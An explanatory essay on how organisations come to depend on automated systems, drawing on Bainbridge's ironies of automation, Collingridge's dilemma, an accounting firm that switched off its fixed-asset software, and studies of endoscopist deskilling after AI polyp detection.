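# Machine-mediated institutions: how organisations come to depend on automated interpretation, analysis and action

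## What it means for an institution to depend on a machine

Courts, banks, hospitals and government departments work through routines in which people read documents, weigh cases, and send letters or payments. Over the past half-century, organisations have handed a growing share of these routines to software, at first to simple programs that follow written rules and more recently to AI systems that learn patterns from data. A *machine-mediated institution* is an organisation that uses automated systems to interpret information, analyse cases or take action as part of its normal work. Almost every large organisation now fits that definition, but they differ in how much of their work they could still do if the systems stopped.

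Interpretation turns raw material into something the organisation can process. For example, software picks out the supplier, date and amount from a scanned invoice. Analysis produces a judgement about a case, as when a program compares a benefit claimant's declared income with tax records and flags a mismatch. Action changes something in the world, as when a bank's software blocks a payment card without any employee taking part. None of this requires modern AI. Comparing two income figures, for example, takes only a few lines of ordinary code.

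Interpretation, analysis and action make different demands on a person who has to take over from the machine. Reading invoices takes time, judging a claim takes training, and blocking a stolen card takes authority and speed. Errors also carry over from one function to the next, so a misread amount on an invoice will make a later analysis wrong even if its reasoning is sound.

### Use, reliance, dependence

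An office *uses* a system when the output enters its work in any way. A benefits officer who runs a claim through the software and then works it out again herself is only using the system. *Reliance* means acting on the output without checking it independently, and it begins when she stops doing her own calculation. Reliance is usually what the organisation bought the system for, since checking every output would take about as much work as doing everything without it.

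An institution *depends* on a system when it cannot perform a function to the required standard, in the time available, without it. Reliance is the habit of using a system, whether or not the institution could manage without it. A shopkeeper who trusts the till's arithmetic relies on the till but does not depend on it, because he could add up a basket on paper while the customer waits. The standard and time limit matter because an institution might be able to manage without the system if they were relaxed. A tax office, for example, could assess every return by hand if it had ten years to do so.

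The *exit cost* of a system is the money, time and lost performance needed to replace it or to return to working without it. *Lock-in* occurs when exit costs keep an institution with a system or supplier it would not choose if it were starting again. An institution can depend on a system without being locked in. For example, a charity with 200 staff may be unable to run its payroll on time without software but free to move to a rival product next quarter. A hospital is locked in if its doctors dislike their records system but it keeps the system because moving ten years of patient files would cost too much.

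Even so, those doctors may notice at once when the screen shows the wrong blood group. *Pathological dependence* is a working term for the case where that safeguard has gone too, and the institution can neither detect the system's errors nor withdraw at a tolerable cost. Both halves have to hold. (The same questions arise at the scale of a society, where Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, hold that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment while people keep effective decision rights and replacement options.)

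Not every institution passes through these conditions in order. A laboratory that checks its analyser with control samples in every batch does not rely on it blindly, but still depends on it because it has no other way to make the measurement.

### Why most dependence is harmless

No modern office could work without electricity, and few large employers could pay their staff on time without payroll software, which is mostly simple rule-following code. Nobody suggests that they practise working without electricity. Failures are easy to notice in both cases, because the lights go out in a power cut and an employee who is paid the wrong salary sees it on the payslip and complains. Both also have substitutes. A hospital can own a generator, and because payroll follows published tax rules, another supplier can apply them, as can an accountant with a spreadsheet if necessary.

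Dependence is harmful when the institution can neither see the machine's errors nor stop using it. Suppose a child-protection department lets a model decide which families get a home visit. An employee can find a payroll mistake on a payslip, but a family that the model wrongly passes over receives nothing that shows the mistake. If the department has also let go the people who used to make that judgement, it can't see the errors or stop using the model. The stakes are higher when the function is important, but importance alone does not make dependence harmful. Electricity matters more than nearly anything else an office buys, and depending on it is not harmful in this way.

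A machine's failure can cause a crisis even when people notice it at once, if the institution has no other way to do the work. In the summer of 2012, a faulty update to ordinary banking software at the Royal Bank of Scotland cut millions of customers off from their money, in some cases for days. Everyone knew about the failure almost immediately, but the bank had no alternative means of processing the payments. When an institution has no alternative and the failure is also hidden, the failure can continue for years.

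### An invented office

A hypothetical office receives 1,000 cases a day and employs 50 officers, who each decide 20. It then buys a system that decides cases automatically, and it keeps 10 of the officers to handle queries and sign off results. Service continues as before.

*Fallback capacity* is the share of its normal workload that an institution could still handle to standard if someone switched the system off today. If an office receives 1,000 cases a day and has ten officers who can each decide 20, its fallback capacity is 20%. Without the system, 800 cases a day go undecided. If the office takes 125 working days, about six months, to recruit and train 40 more officers, and they all start at the end of that period, the backlog reaches 100,000 cases. If they start at a steady rate over the period instead, it reaches about half that.

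Even after rehiring brings the office back to its original 50 officers, the backlog stays at 100,000 cases, because they decide 1,000 cases a day and 1,000 new ones come in. A new applicant therefore waits 100 working days for an answer. The office would need another 20 officers to clear the backlog within 250 working days.

Here is the office's position the day before the failure, compared with its position before automation.

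| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases decided per day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Backlog | 0 | 0 |
| Officers | 50 | 10 |
| Cases per officer per day | 20 | 100 |
| Fallback capacity | 100% | 20% |

A monthly report would normally include every row of that table except the last, and on those rows the office looks as good as before or better. Accuracy figures would not supply the missing information, because they are based on decisions made while the system is running. Uptime records would not supply it either, because they show how often the system has failed but not what happens when it does. Suppose a second office uses the same software, but moved its 40 officers to other duties and has them decide cases by hand one day a month. Its output, speed and error rate match the first office's, but its cost per case is higher, so it looks like the worse-run office.

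When an office raises its reported productivity by cutting staff, its fallback capacity falls by the same factor. Fallback capacity is the share of the daily caseload that officers could decide by hand. If each officer can decide *k* cases a day by hand, and the office reports *p* cases per officer per day with the system running, that share is *k* divided by *p*. If *k* is 20, fallback capacity is 100% when *p* is 20 and 20% when *p* is 100.

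A manager could do this division herself only if she knew *k*, the rate at which her officers could work by hand today. Nobody has worked by hand since the system arrived, so she has no current measurement of it. If the rate has slipped from 20 to 12, fallback capacity is 12%, and the backlog after 125 days is 110,000. To find the true rate, the institution would need a *withdrawal test*, a planned period of working without the system to measure what it can still do.

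### Bainbridge and the people who stay

There is good reason to think that *k* will slip. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the operators of industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She was writing about the control equipment of her day, which was nothing like modern AI. She observed that designers tended to see human operators as unreliable and tried to remove them. But this leaves operators with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. Their remaining job is to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

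Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade with disuse. When an experienced operator changes the level of a process, he makes few moves and the output settles smoothly, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. An expert who has only watched for long enough may have become a novice again. He also needs more skill than usual when he takes over, because something has already gone wrong.

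Knowledge also fades without use. People retrieve easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves better by acting on it and seeing what happens than in a classroom. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. This decline in people's ability to do a task because a system does it for them is called *skill erosion*, or deskilling. In the invented office, the 10 who stay are probably veterans. The 20% depends on their skills, so the office loses it when they retire, even if the software stays the same.

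Monitoring a machine is no easier than taking over from it. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person can keep effective watch for only about half an hour when very little happens on the display. An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention because, as Bainbridge remarks, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

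A worse problem is that the organisation installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, yet asks the operator to judge whether the computer is deciding well. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task, since there is no clear reason to prefer the operator's judgement when the two disagree.

People in that position tend to accept the system's output over other evidence, including evidence that it is wrong. This tendency is called *automation bias*, and it differs from reliance. An officer who relies on the software never opens the claimant's bank statement, while an officer with automation bias reads the statement, sees that it contradicts the software, and follows the software anyway. Bainbridge does not use the term, but she observes that operators stop monitoring equipment effectively after it has run acceptably for a long period, and one would expect automation bias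 in those conditions. Deferring to the software is often right. If it is correct in 95 disagreements out of 100, the officer should usually yield, but she may be unable to tell which five it got wrong, and her signature will look the same on all 100 files.

Bainbridge's remedies all have drawbacks. Operators could take manual control briefly each shift, or practise on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. Where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the greatest spending on training because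 their operators get so little practice.

Some of the time pressure of a control room disappears in an office. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not short of time, and a claims officer can spend an hour on a hard file where a pilot has seconds. In the invented office, though, the volume of 800 files a day brings the time pressure back. Offices also lack a plant's gauges and alarms, so a wrongly refused claim can go unnoticed. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) uses case studies from three technology-critical domains to find where Bainbridge's ironies persist three decades later. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to training and procedures. It argues that organisations treat variation in how people perform as a liability, although few of these measures would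 work without people's capacity to adapt. An office that cuts its staff to the minimum also reduces that capacity.

### Collingridge and the problem of timing

The invented office would do well to find out how the system behaves before letting anyone go, but David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why this is hard. Early on, a technology is easy to change but too little is known about its harms to justify changing it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." In his example, the car's design was easy to change in 1908, but nobody could foresee leaded petrol and smog as social problems. Once those problems were obvious, changing the car meant changing a great deal else.

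Collingridge called this hardening *entrenchment*, meaning that other technologies adjust to the new one until changing it means changing them too. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, connect it to the economists' idea of lock-in and list his signs of an inflexible technology, which include long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He had nuclear power and high-rise housing in mind. A software subscription shows hardly any of these signs to the office that buys it. It arrives in weeks and the contract may run for a year, so by these signs the decision looks easy to reverse, but the staffing, which the contract doesn't mention, is inflexible.

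Liebert and Schmidt (2010) complain in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that Collingridge is not very specific about what counts as early and late. For a single institution, we can be more specific and say that the late stage begins when the people who could do the work by hand have left. In the invented office, that may happen in the first year, well before anyone could notice a pattern of errors that takes longer to emerge, such as wrongful refusals discovered only on appeal.

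Collingridge argued that because prediction fails, decision-makers should choose options that are easy to correct, where they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at small cost. He accepted that this flexibility is usually expensive.

That concession opens Collingridge to a serious objection. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) asks how much people should spend on flexibility. The answer depends on how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be, and Collingridge says nobody can know this at the start. If no one in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, no one could have worked out how much to spend on monitoring it. Collingridge held that one can judge flexibility by examining the system alone, without forecasting how it will meet the world. Croy replies that people build systems to get benefits that exceed costs,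 not to get flexibility, and that without some forecast they cannot tell whether flexibility is worth its cost. He says that under real ignorance one might as well choose at random.

If the invented office keeps all 50 officers on casework, the system saves nothing. But Collingridge's principle does not specify whether the office should keep 15 or 30 instead.

Croy responds to the dilemma by arguing that knowledge comes in degrees. An electric car was new in 1990, but people could forecast its effects far better than anyone could forecast the effects of the car in 1908. The historical record supports him. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that societies did well with many hazards that the dilemma would seem to put beyond control, including civil aviation. The article reports the most success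 where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was already familiar.

Dependence looks like a hazard of that kind. Fading skills, slow recruitment and growing backlogs are old and well-understood problems, whatever the software, and an office can roughly estimate how long an outage might last and what it would cost. That estimate is enough to start arguing about 15 officers or 30. It is less clear that anyone can forecast the system's own errors. The same article places artificial intelligence among the loosely defined technologies whose risks depend heavily on how people use them, and which have been hardest to control. Croy's objection therefore refutes the claim that nothing useful can be known early, but it doesn't address the other half of the dilemma, which is that the cost of going back rises while the evidence comes in.

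### Answers without reasons

Everything so far assumes that the institution has a manual method to go back to. The invented office decided cases by hand before it automated, and presumably still has its written rules. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, has described a situation in which no such rules exist. He calls it *intellectual debt*: people gain an answer that works without knowing why, use it at once, and leave the explanation for later.

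Medicine has long carried such debt. Doctors gave patients aspirin for most of a century before anyone could explain how it worked, and it was reasonable not to wait. Zittrain worries that machine learning, in which a program finds statistical patterns in past examples, produces answers that nobody can explain in many fields. This debt differs from *technical debt*, the engineers' term for the extra work that hasty software fixes create later. With enough effort, an engineer can usually trace what an old banking program does, but a model that predicts which claims are fraudulent may contain no rule that anyone could write down for a claims officer.

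This weakens both of the safeguards that keep an institution's dependence harmless. Someone who knows why a method works can often tell when it is about to fail because the conditions it needs have changed, but someone who knows only that it has worked so far gets no such warning. Language models complicate this a little, since they will write out reasons for an answer on request. A reviewer can check these reasons, but even fluent ones do not always accurately describe what produced the answer.

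Dependence is also harder to reverse when a machine does a task better than people ever did. An office that automated its own written rules can rehire 40 people and teach them the rules. But if an office adopted a model because it found patterns no officer had ever seen, no amount of hiring will restore the function to its current standard, because no person ever performed it at that standard. The office might accept a lower standard for a while, but it would have to decide in advance how low that standard could be.

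Zittrain would let institutions use machine-made answers that have no theory behind them, but he proposes that they keep a balance sheet of where they use them and worry in proportion to the stakes. A pizza recipe needs no theory, while a medical prediction deserves a serious effort to find one.

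## An accounting firm that switched off its software

Unlike the invented office, which lost its fallback capacity by letting 40 officers go, a real accounting firm in Northern Europe lost it while keeping its accountants. For at least seven years the firm used a specialised program to account for its clients' fixed assets (the buildings, machines and vehicles that a company buys to use for years). In 2015 it switched the program off and expected its accountants to do the work themselves, but they couldn't.

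*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller account. The researchers found the case by accident in November 2016, while interviewing 13 of the firm's accountants and managers about automation in general. Three experienced accountants said they were struggling with work that the old program used to do, and the researchers made this the subject of their study. They also interviewed two people at the program's supplier and a director of the national association of accounting firms. In 2017 and 2020 they interviewed the people most affected again. In all, they conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, totalling about 25 hours, though only four of the 16 had experienced the loss of skill first-hand. The staff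 names are pseudonyms.

### What the program did

Fixed assets are awkward to account for because a company reports their falling value twice, once in its accounts and once to the tax office, under different rules. Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000. In its accounts it writes off €10,000 a year, while the tax rules let it write off a quarter of the remaining value each year. After one year the machine is valued at €90,000 in the accounts and €75,000 for tax, so someone has to record a difference of €15,000. After two years the difference is €23,750. This example is invented, but the firm's real clients included energy companies with very large plants. Unrecorded differences can build up over several years and become hard to trace. The law changed often and official guidance was thin, so accountants learned the job mainly by doing it.

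Until 2008 the firm's accountants did much of this by hand, although the 2018 paper dates the program's arrival a few years earlier. With the new program, an accountant entered the purchase price and chose a depreciation method. The program then calculated both sets of figures, matched them, and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, Rinta-Kahila describes it as rule-based software with no machine learning.

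The firm took some precautions. The program could show how it had reached a figure, and the supplier ran training. Managers also appointed one accountant as "key user", who attended outside courses and passed the new rules on to colleagues.

### What broke

Senior managers dropped the program because they wanted one standard accounting system across the company, not because of its quality. The system they chose had no functions specific to fixed assets, and they did not realise how much of the work the old program had been doing. Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets* quotes Rinta-Kahila on what the firm expected of a fixed-asset accountant at that point: "you should be able to do this". The key user disliked the decision and soon left, and the firm lost much of its remaining expertise.

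The accountants had told the project team which features they wanted in the new system. One said the team left out what it considered a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated the differences between accounting and tax depreciation. Another said the accountants could not ask for everything they needed because they had not known that the old program was doing some of it.

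So the accountants moved to spreadsheets, and nobody allocated the differences. The new system gave no warning. According to the 2023 article, the tax agency and clients began asking some months after the change why balance sheets did not match, although one accountant remembered it as a year. A client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The firm had to hire consultants from the supplier whose product it had dropped, and they traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports. One accountant believed that the authorities would otherwise have imposed sanctions. The change also gave staff more work of a kind they disliked. Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years and had done mostly basic accounting, now spent most of her time on fixed assets.

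### How the firm recovered

The accountants began with an offline copy of the program, in which they could still open old client records. They extracted spreadsheets from it to work out how it had calculated its figures, which was enough for the simpler cases. They also studied the tax rules and the program's manual, asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law, and worked through hard cases together. As they learned, they wrote their own manuals.

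Managers sent staff to Chamber of Commerce courses, set up workshops around example cases, and this time made attendance compulsory. They also stopped relying on one person to hold the knowledge. The team was now supposed to solve problems itself and go to its leader only as a last resort. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that by mid-2017 skills were clearly improving and the firm was trying to automate the repetitive parts again.

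*AI Debris*, a 2026 paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, draws on this case for its idea of "capability debris", which is that removing a system does not bring back the skills it displaced. The paper is right that the skills did not return by themselves, but at this firm they did return within about two years. The firm was lucky to have written tax rules, old records that showed worked answers, and a supplier that was still in business and willing to help.

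### The loops

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain how the accountants lost the skill using "shifting the burden", a pattern from system dynamics, the study of how effects feed back on their causes. For example, someone who is short of energy can exercise and sleep properly, which takes weeks to help, or drink coffee, which helps at once. The more she relies on coffee, the less she does about the real problem, and the more coffee she needs.

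The firm's accountants had a slow, complicated task. They could make it easier by paying close attention and becoming good at it, or by handing it to the program. The researchers call close attention "mindful conduction" and arrange its causes and effects in four loops.

| Loop | Chain of effects |
|---|---|
| Mindfulness | heavier task → closer attention → more skill → lighter task |
| Reliance | heavier task → more reliance → lighter task |
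| Individual skill erosion | more reliance → complacency → less attention → less skill → heavier task → more reliance |
| Organisational skill erosion | more reliance → better results for the firm → complacent managers → weaker enforcement of training → less attention → less skill → heavier task → more reliance |

The mindfulness and reliance loops each reduce the problem that triggers them. In the two skill-erosion loops, reliance leads to more reliance, so these loops reinforce themselves.

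Complacency here means assuming that all is well without checking. The accountants became complacent because, in their experience, the program got the answers right. When the researchers asked Sue whether relying on it had been dangerous, she said no, because it worked. The accountants then paid less attention to three parts of the job. They lost awareness of the activity, since they rarely used the function that explained the program's steps. They also neglected their own competence. Amy, another accountant, often stopped listening in training sessions because the supplier would build any new rule into the program anyway. Finally, they stopped checking the output. When the tax office asked a question, Mary, a colleague, copied the program's suggested answer into the reply.

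Once accountants stop paying attention to a task, they lose skill at it because they forget what they knew and don't learn the rules that have changed since. They would then find the task harder to do by hand, which gives them more reason to leave it to the program.

The organisational loop works through managers. The program improved results by freeing hours for other work, so nobody could make a business case for protecting a skill the firm did not seem to need. The firm required only the key user to be trained and never assessed what anyone else knew. Outside pressure can interrupt this loop. In hospitals, for example, public demands to keep staff competent may outweigh managers' complacency.

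The accountants also came to depend more on the program because it was reliable, could handle complicated cases and could explain its results. The explanations could have helped the accountants maintain their own understanding, but they also reassured people who never read them, because anyone who became worried could look up the answer.

The least supported step in the erosion loops is the one from lost skill back to more reliance. While the program ran, the accountants weren't doing the task, so they had no reason to feel it getting harder. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that the added difficulty stays hidden until someone has to do the work. The interviews show this difficulty most clearly after the switch-off, when accountants pleaded with managers to build the missing functions into the new system. Lost skill may also increase reliance because people who no longer understand a process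 find it hard to check its results. But the evidence from before 2015 fits a one-way decline about as well as a spiral. The difference matters to a manager because a fixed amount of practice might hold off a steady decline, while a spiral would become harder to stop the longer she waited.

The diagram shows only the direction of each effect. It cannot say whether an accountant loses the skill in six months or six years, and the researchers say they could not establish when the losses occurred. (*Managing the Human Fallback*, also from 2026, is one of several attempts to put such trade-offs into mathematics.)

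### Why nobody noticed

Bainbridge had warned that operators stop monitoring equipment that has run well for a long time. The accountants' case shows that outside checks can make this worse. Before the firm used the program, the tax office often queried its reports, and each query made an accountant think about the rules. With the program, queries became rare. When auditors and tax officials raised no objections, the accountants took this as proof that all was well. They were right about the reports, but the officials had no way of testing the accountants' own knowledge.

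In an interview with Athow (2025, *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI...*), Penttinen called the program "too perfect" to raise concern. A less reliable program might have better protected the accountants' skills, because each mistake would have made somebody check the calculation.

Managers had even less information. Carol, who headed the unit, was highly proficient in fixed-asset accounting and thought the accountants should be able to do it too, whatever the software did. But nobody asked them where their numbers came from until after the change, which was too late. When Carol then asked one of them about some numbers in a tax report, the accountant said they came from the program's report.

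The employees liked the software because it took over a job they found tedious, but management removed it. In many disputes over automation, managers introduce a machine that employees resent, so Rinta-Kahila and colleagues called this case "reverse luddism". The accountants remained legally responsible for reports they did not fully understand, and serious misreporting can lead to a prison sentence, according to the 2018 paper.

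### How much the case can prove

Nobody tested the accountants' skills before, during or after their use of the program, so the evidence for lost skill is what they remembered and what they later found they could not do. The first interviews took place the year after the switch-off, when staff were still under strain and had an obvious reason to talk about the program's absence. The unallocated differences were a real failure that clients and officials noticed. The staff's accounts also agree with one another, but four colleagues who had been through the same difficult months would probably tell similar stories.

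Some of the accountants may never have had the skill. According to the 2018 paper, one of the two main accountants interviewed had not done fixed-asset accounting before the program was introduced. According to the 2023 article, Amy and Mary had experience of standard cases, but their knowledge had never become as deep as Sue's. The article counts this as skill erosion too, because its definition includes skills that people fail to develop. The remedies differ, though, because Sue needed to refresh what she once knew, while a newer colleague needed to learn it for the first time. Of the five accountants with fixed-asset duties who gave interviews, only Sue had clearly worked at the firm before the program arrived. The firm could therefore have lost much of the skill through ordinary staff turnover, even if nobody had forgotten anything.

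The firm's difficulties can also be blamed on how it removed the program rather than on the program itself. The managers did not list what the program did before dropping it, and nothing in either paper suggests that they retrained anyone beforehand or ran the old and new methods side by side. If they had bought another program with the same functions, clients would probably not have noticed. The accountants' manager took roughly this view. He was deeply frustrated that the firm had removed the program without an equivalent replacement, and Rinta-Kahila reports that he still considers such software highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught his team off guard. He told the researchers that margins in outsourced accounting were too thin for so much manual work. Yet he also called the change a return to the roots and said that he could never undervalue know-how.

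His view is fair to the program, which worked well for years, but the firm's reliance on it was part of the reason the removal went badly. A careful plan would have needed a list of everything the program did, and the people best placed to write that list no longer knew. If they had still understood the task, they would have had to work many extra hours without the program, but they would have known that someone had to allocate the differences. The firm could probably have avoided most of the damage by asking the accountants to process one client by hand before it cancelled anything.

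By the definitions used earlier, the firm was dependent on the program, and its dependence met one of the two conditions for being pathological, because the accountants could not have detected an error by the program. The firm was still able to stop using it. Doing so meant paying for consultants and training and losing some of its clients' trust, but the firm could bear these losses.

### Evidence from elsewhere

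In late 2022 and early 2023, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues discussed their model with two people at each of two other accounting companies. All four recognised the problem and found the model useful, which shows that the model makes sense to practitioners, but not that skills at those companies had declined. The group has since prepared a teaching case about the problem, *Navigating the Challenges of Cognitive Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Ruissalo and colleagues). Aalto University's list of recent publications by Ruissalo, one of the co-authors, includes no test of the model at a second firm.

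Research on older business software is mixed. Some studies found that workers lost skills, while others found that they exchanged knowledge of the task for knowledge of the system. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that studies done while the software is running may miss the loss of skills. They may be right, but one could use this argument to dismiss almost any finding of no harm. Testing it would require comparing firms that kept a program with similar firms that dropped it, as the 2018 paper proposes.

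Newer studies of AI support parts of the model. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves. On simple problems, confidence in solving them unaided rose from 95.2% to 100%, while confidence in checking answers fell from 100% to 86.4%. On difficult problems, both fell. The loss of confidence in checking resembles what happened to the accountants, although confidence is a poor substitute for measured skill. Shaping Tomorrow's *Competence Debt* (2026) gives a second-hand summary of randomised trials with 1,222 participants, in which people who had used AI did worse and gave up sooner once it was removed. The effect appeared after 10 to 15 minutes, which suggests reduced effort more than the slow forgetting that the accountants described.

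Other findings limit the model. *Skill Development, Maintenance, Erosion, and Revaluation*, an interview study of 38 professionals who use generative AI, found that they saw it building and maintaining some skills as well as eroding others. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the field evidence that AI leaves people less able to work without it. It finds one contested study of doctors and some small or correlational results, while a large record from earlier technologies points the other way. The accounting firm shows that the loss can happen but not how often, because it is a single firm that the researchers studied in depth after they had already found the loss there.

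The organisational loop may also start earlier than the model suggests. Managers at the accounting firm neglected training after years of good results from the software, but recruiters in a Swiss study were ready to cut it before the software had produced any. In *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, Gschwendt and Schilter presented recruiters at more than 2,800 Swiss firms with hypothetical automation plans. The recruiters planned to offer fewer training positions, and planned larger cuts when they expected automation to take over a larger share of the tasks or to arrive sooner.

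## Doctors who lose an AI detection tool

Nobody had measured the accountants' skill, but hospitals already measure the skill of endoscopists, the doctors who examine the gut with a camera. Researchers in Poland and Norway have used these measurements to find out what happens when endoscopists get used to an AI tool and then work without it.

In a colonoscopy, the doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the patient's large bowel and inspects the lining while drawing the tube back out. She looks mainly for growths called polyps. Some polyps are *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer over several years, so she removes those she finds. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) cites pooled results from patients who had two examinations in a row, which put the share of missed adenomas at 26%.

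The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. European and American professional societies set a minimum of 25% for screening examinations. The rate depends partly on the patients, since older people have more adenomas, but doctors also differ widely. In one large study of 136 doctors, it ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%, and each additional percentage point was associated with about a 3% lower risk of later cancer.

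Unlike the accountants' rule-based program, computer-aided detection uses a neural network trained on example images. It analyses the camera's video as the doctor works and marks anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove. Across 44 randomised trials, the detection rate was 44.7% with the tools and 36.7% without. Many of the extra adenomas were very small, and nobody has yet shown that the tools prevent cancers.

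### Detection before and after the tool

Four Polish colonoscopy centres began using an AI detection tool between 25 November and 14 December 2021, as part of a larger trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the tool arrived with those the same doctors did on off days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the tool arrived, when the doctors were still getting used to it.

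Nineteen endoscopists performed the 1,443 examinations. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when the tool was off, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

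A six-point fall means that doctors find an adenoma in 60 fewer people per 1,000 patients, although the interval runs from 16 to 105. If the patients in the two periods were alike, those 60 people went home with an undetected adenoma. Most of the missed growths were probably small. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, and the doctors found six cancers before the tool arrived and eight afterwards.

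### What else changed that winter

The trial randomised which examinations used AI, but could not randomise whether a patient came before or after the tool arrived. The earlier period fell mostly in autumn and the later one in winter. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the later period, up from 795 in the earlier one. The waiting-list patients may have had fewer adenomas than the autumn patients. The doctors may also have hurried, although it is unclear whether they were busier overall, since the screening work had stopped. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, that the study has no figures for how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

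Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' sex and age, but divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou thinks differences between the two groups probably remain. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

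On days when the tool was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, lower than the 28.4% they had found in the autumn without it, though this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of these tools by comparing AI with doctors whose unaided performance AI had already weakened. This is possible, but Zhou points out that it depends on whether the unaided doctors in each trial had used AI before. The low rate on AI days could also be explained by the winter patients having fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate with and without the tool.

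The fall was also uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a change small enough to be chance. It fell most at the two centres with the highest starting rates. This could be regression to the mean, with an unusually good autumn followed by a more ordinary winter, although detection fell at all four centres.

If the tool did cause the fall, it more plausibly did so by making doctors less attentive than by eroding their skill. Budzyń and colleagues dismiss the possibility that the doctors' skills had drifted for other reasons, because doctors with this much experience were unlikely to change over a few months. The same reasoning makes it hard to believe that they forgot how to recognise an adenoma in three months, especially as they kept working without the tool on some days. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that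 doctors who get used to the tool become less focused and less motivated without it, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the tool was on. A doctor who has stopped searching carefully might start again soon after the tool is gone for good.

### A trial that took the tool away

A Norwegian trial tested this more directly. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) Each doctor worked without a detection tool, then with one, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. Together they performed 5,013 examinations.

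The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national registry uses this measure because it does not require a laboratory to confirm the type of polyp.

| Endoscopists | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

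The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the tool. They appear to have kept about half of the gain after the tool was removed, but the patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and both differences make finding a polyp more likely. After adjustment, the odds of finding one were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The experienced doctors' results hardly changed in any phase. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that using the tool led to no lasting gain or loss.

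However, the trial cannot rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also had no group of doctors who never used the tool, and some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14).

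Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors still used the tool on some days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may therefore be temporary, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of knowledge. The outcome measures could also explain the difference. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing tiny adenomas, a count of polyps of 5 mm or more would not show it. The experienced Norwegians also did no better with the tool than without it, perhaps because they ignored it. Some of the doctors in the trial found its sound distracting. If the experienced doctors didn't rely on the tool, they were unlikely to lose skill by using it.

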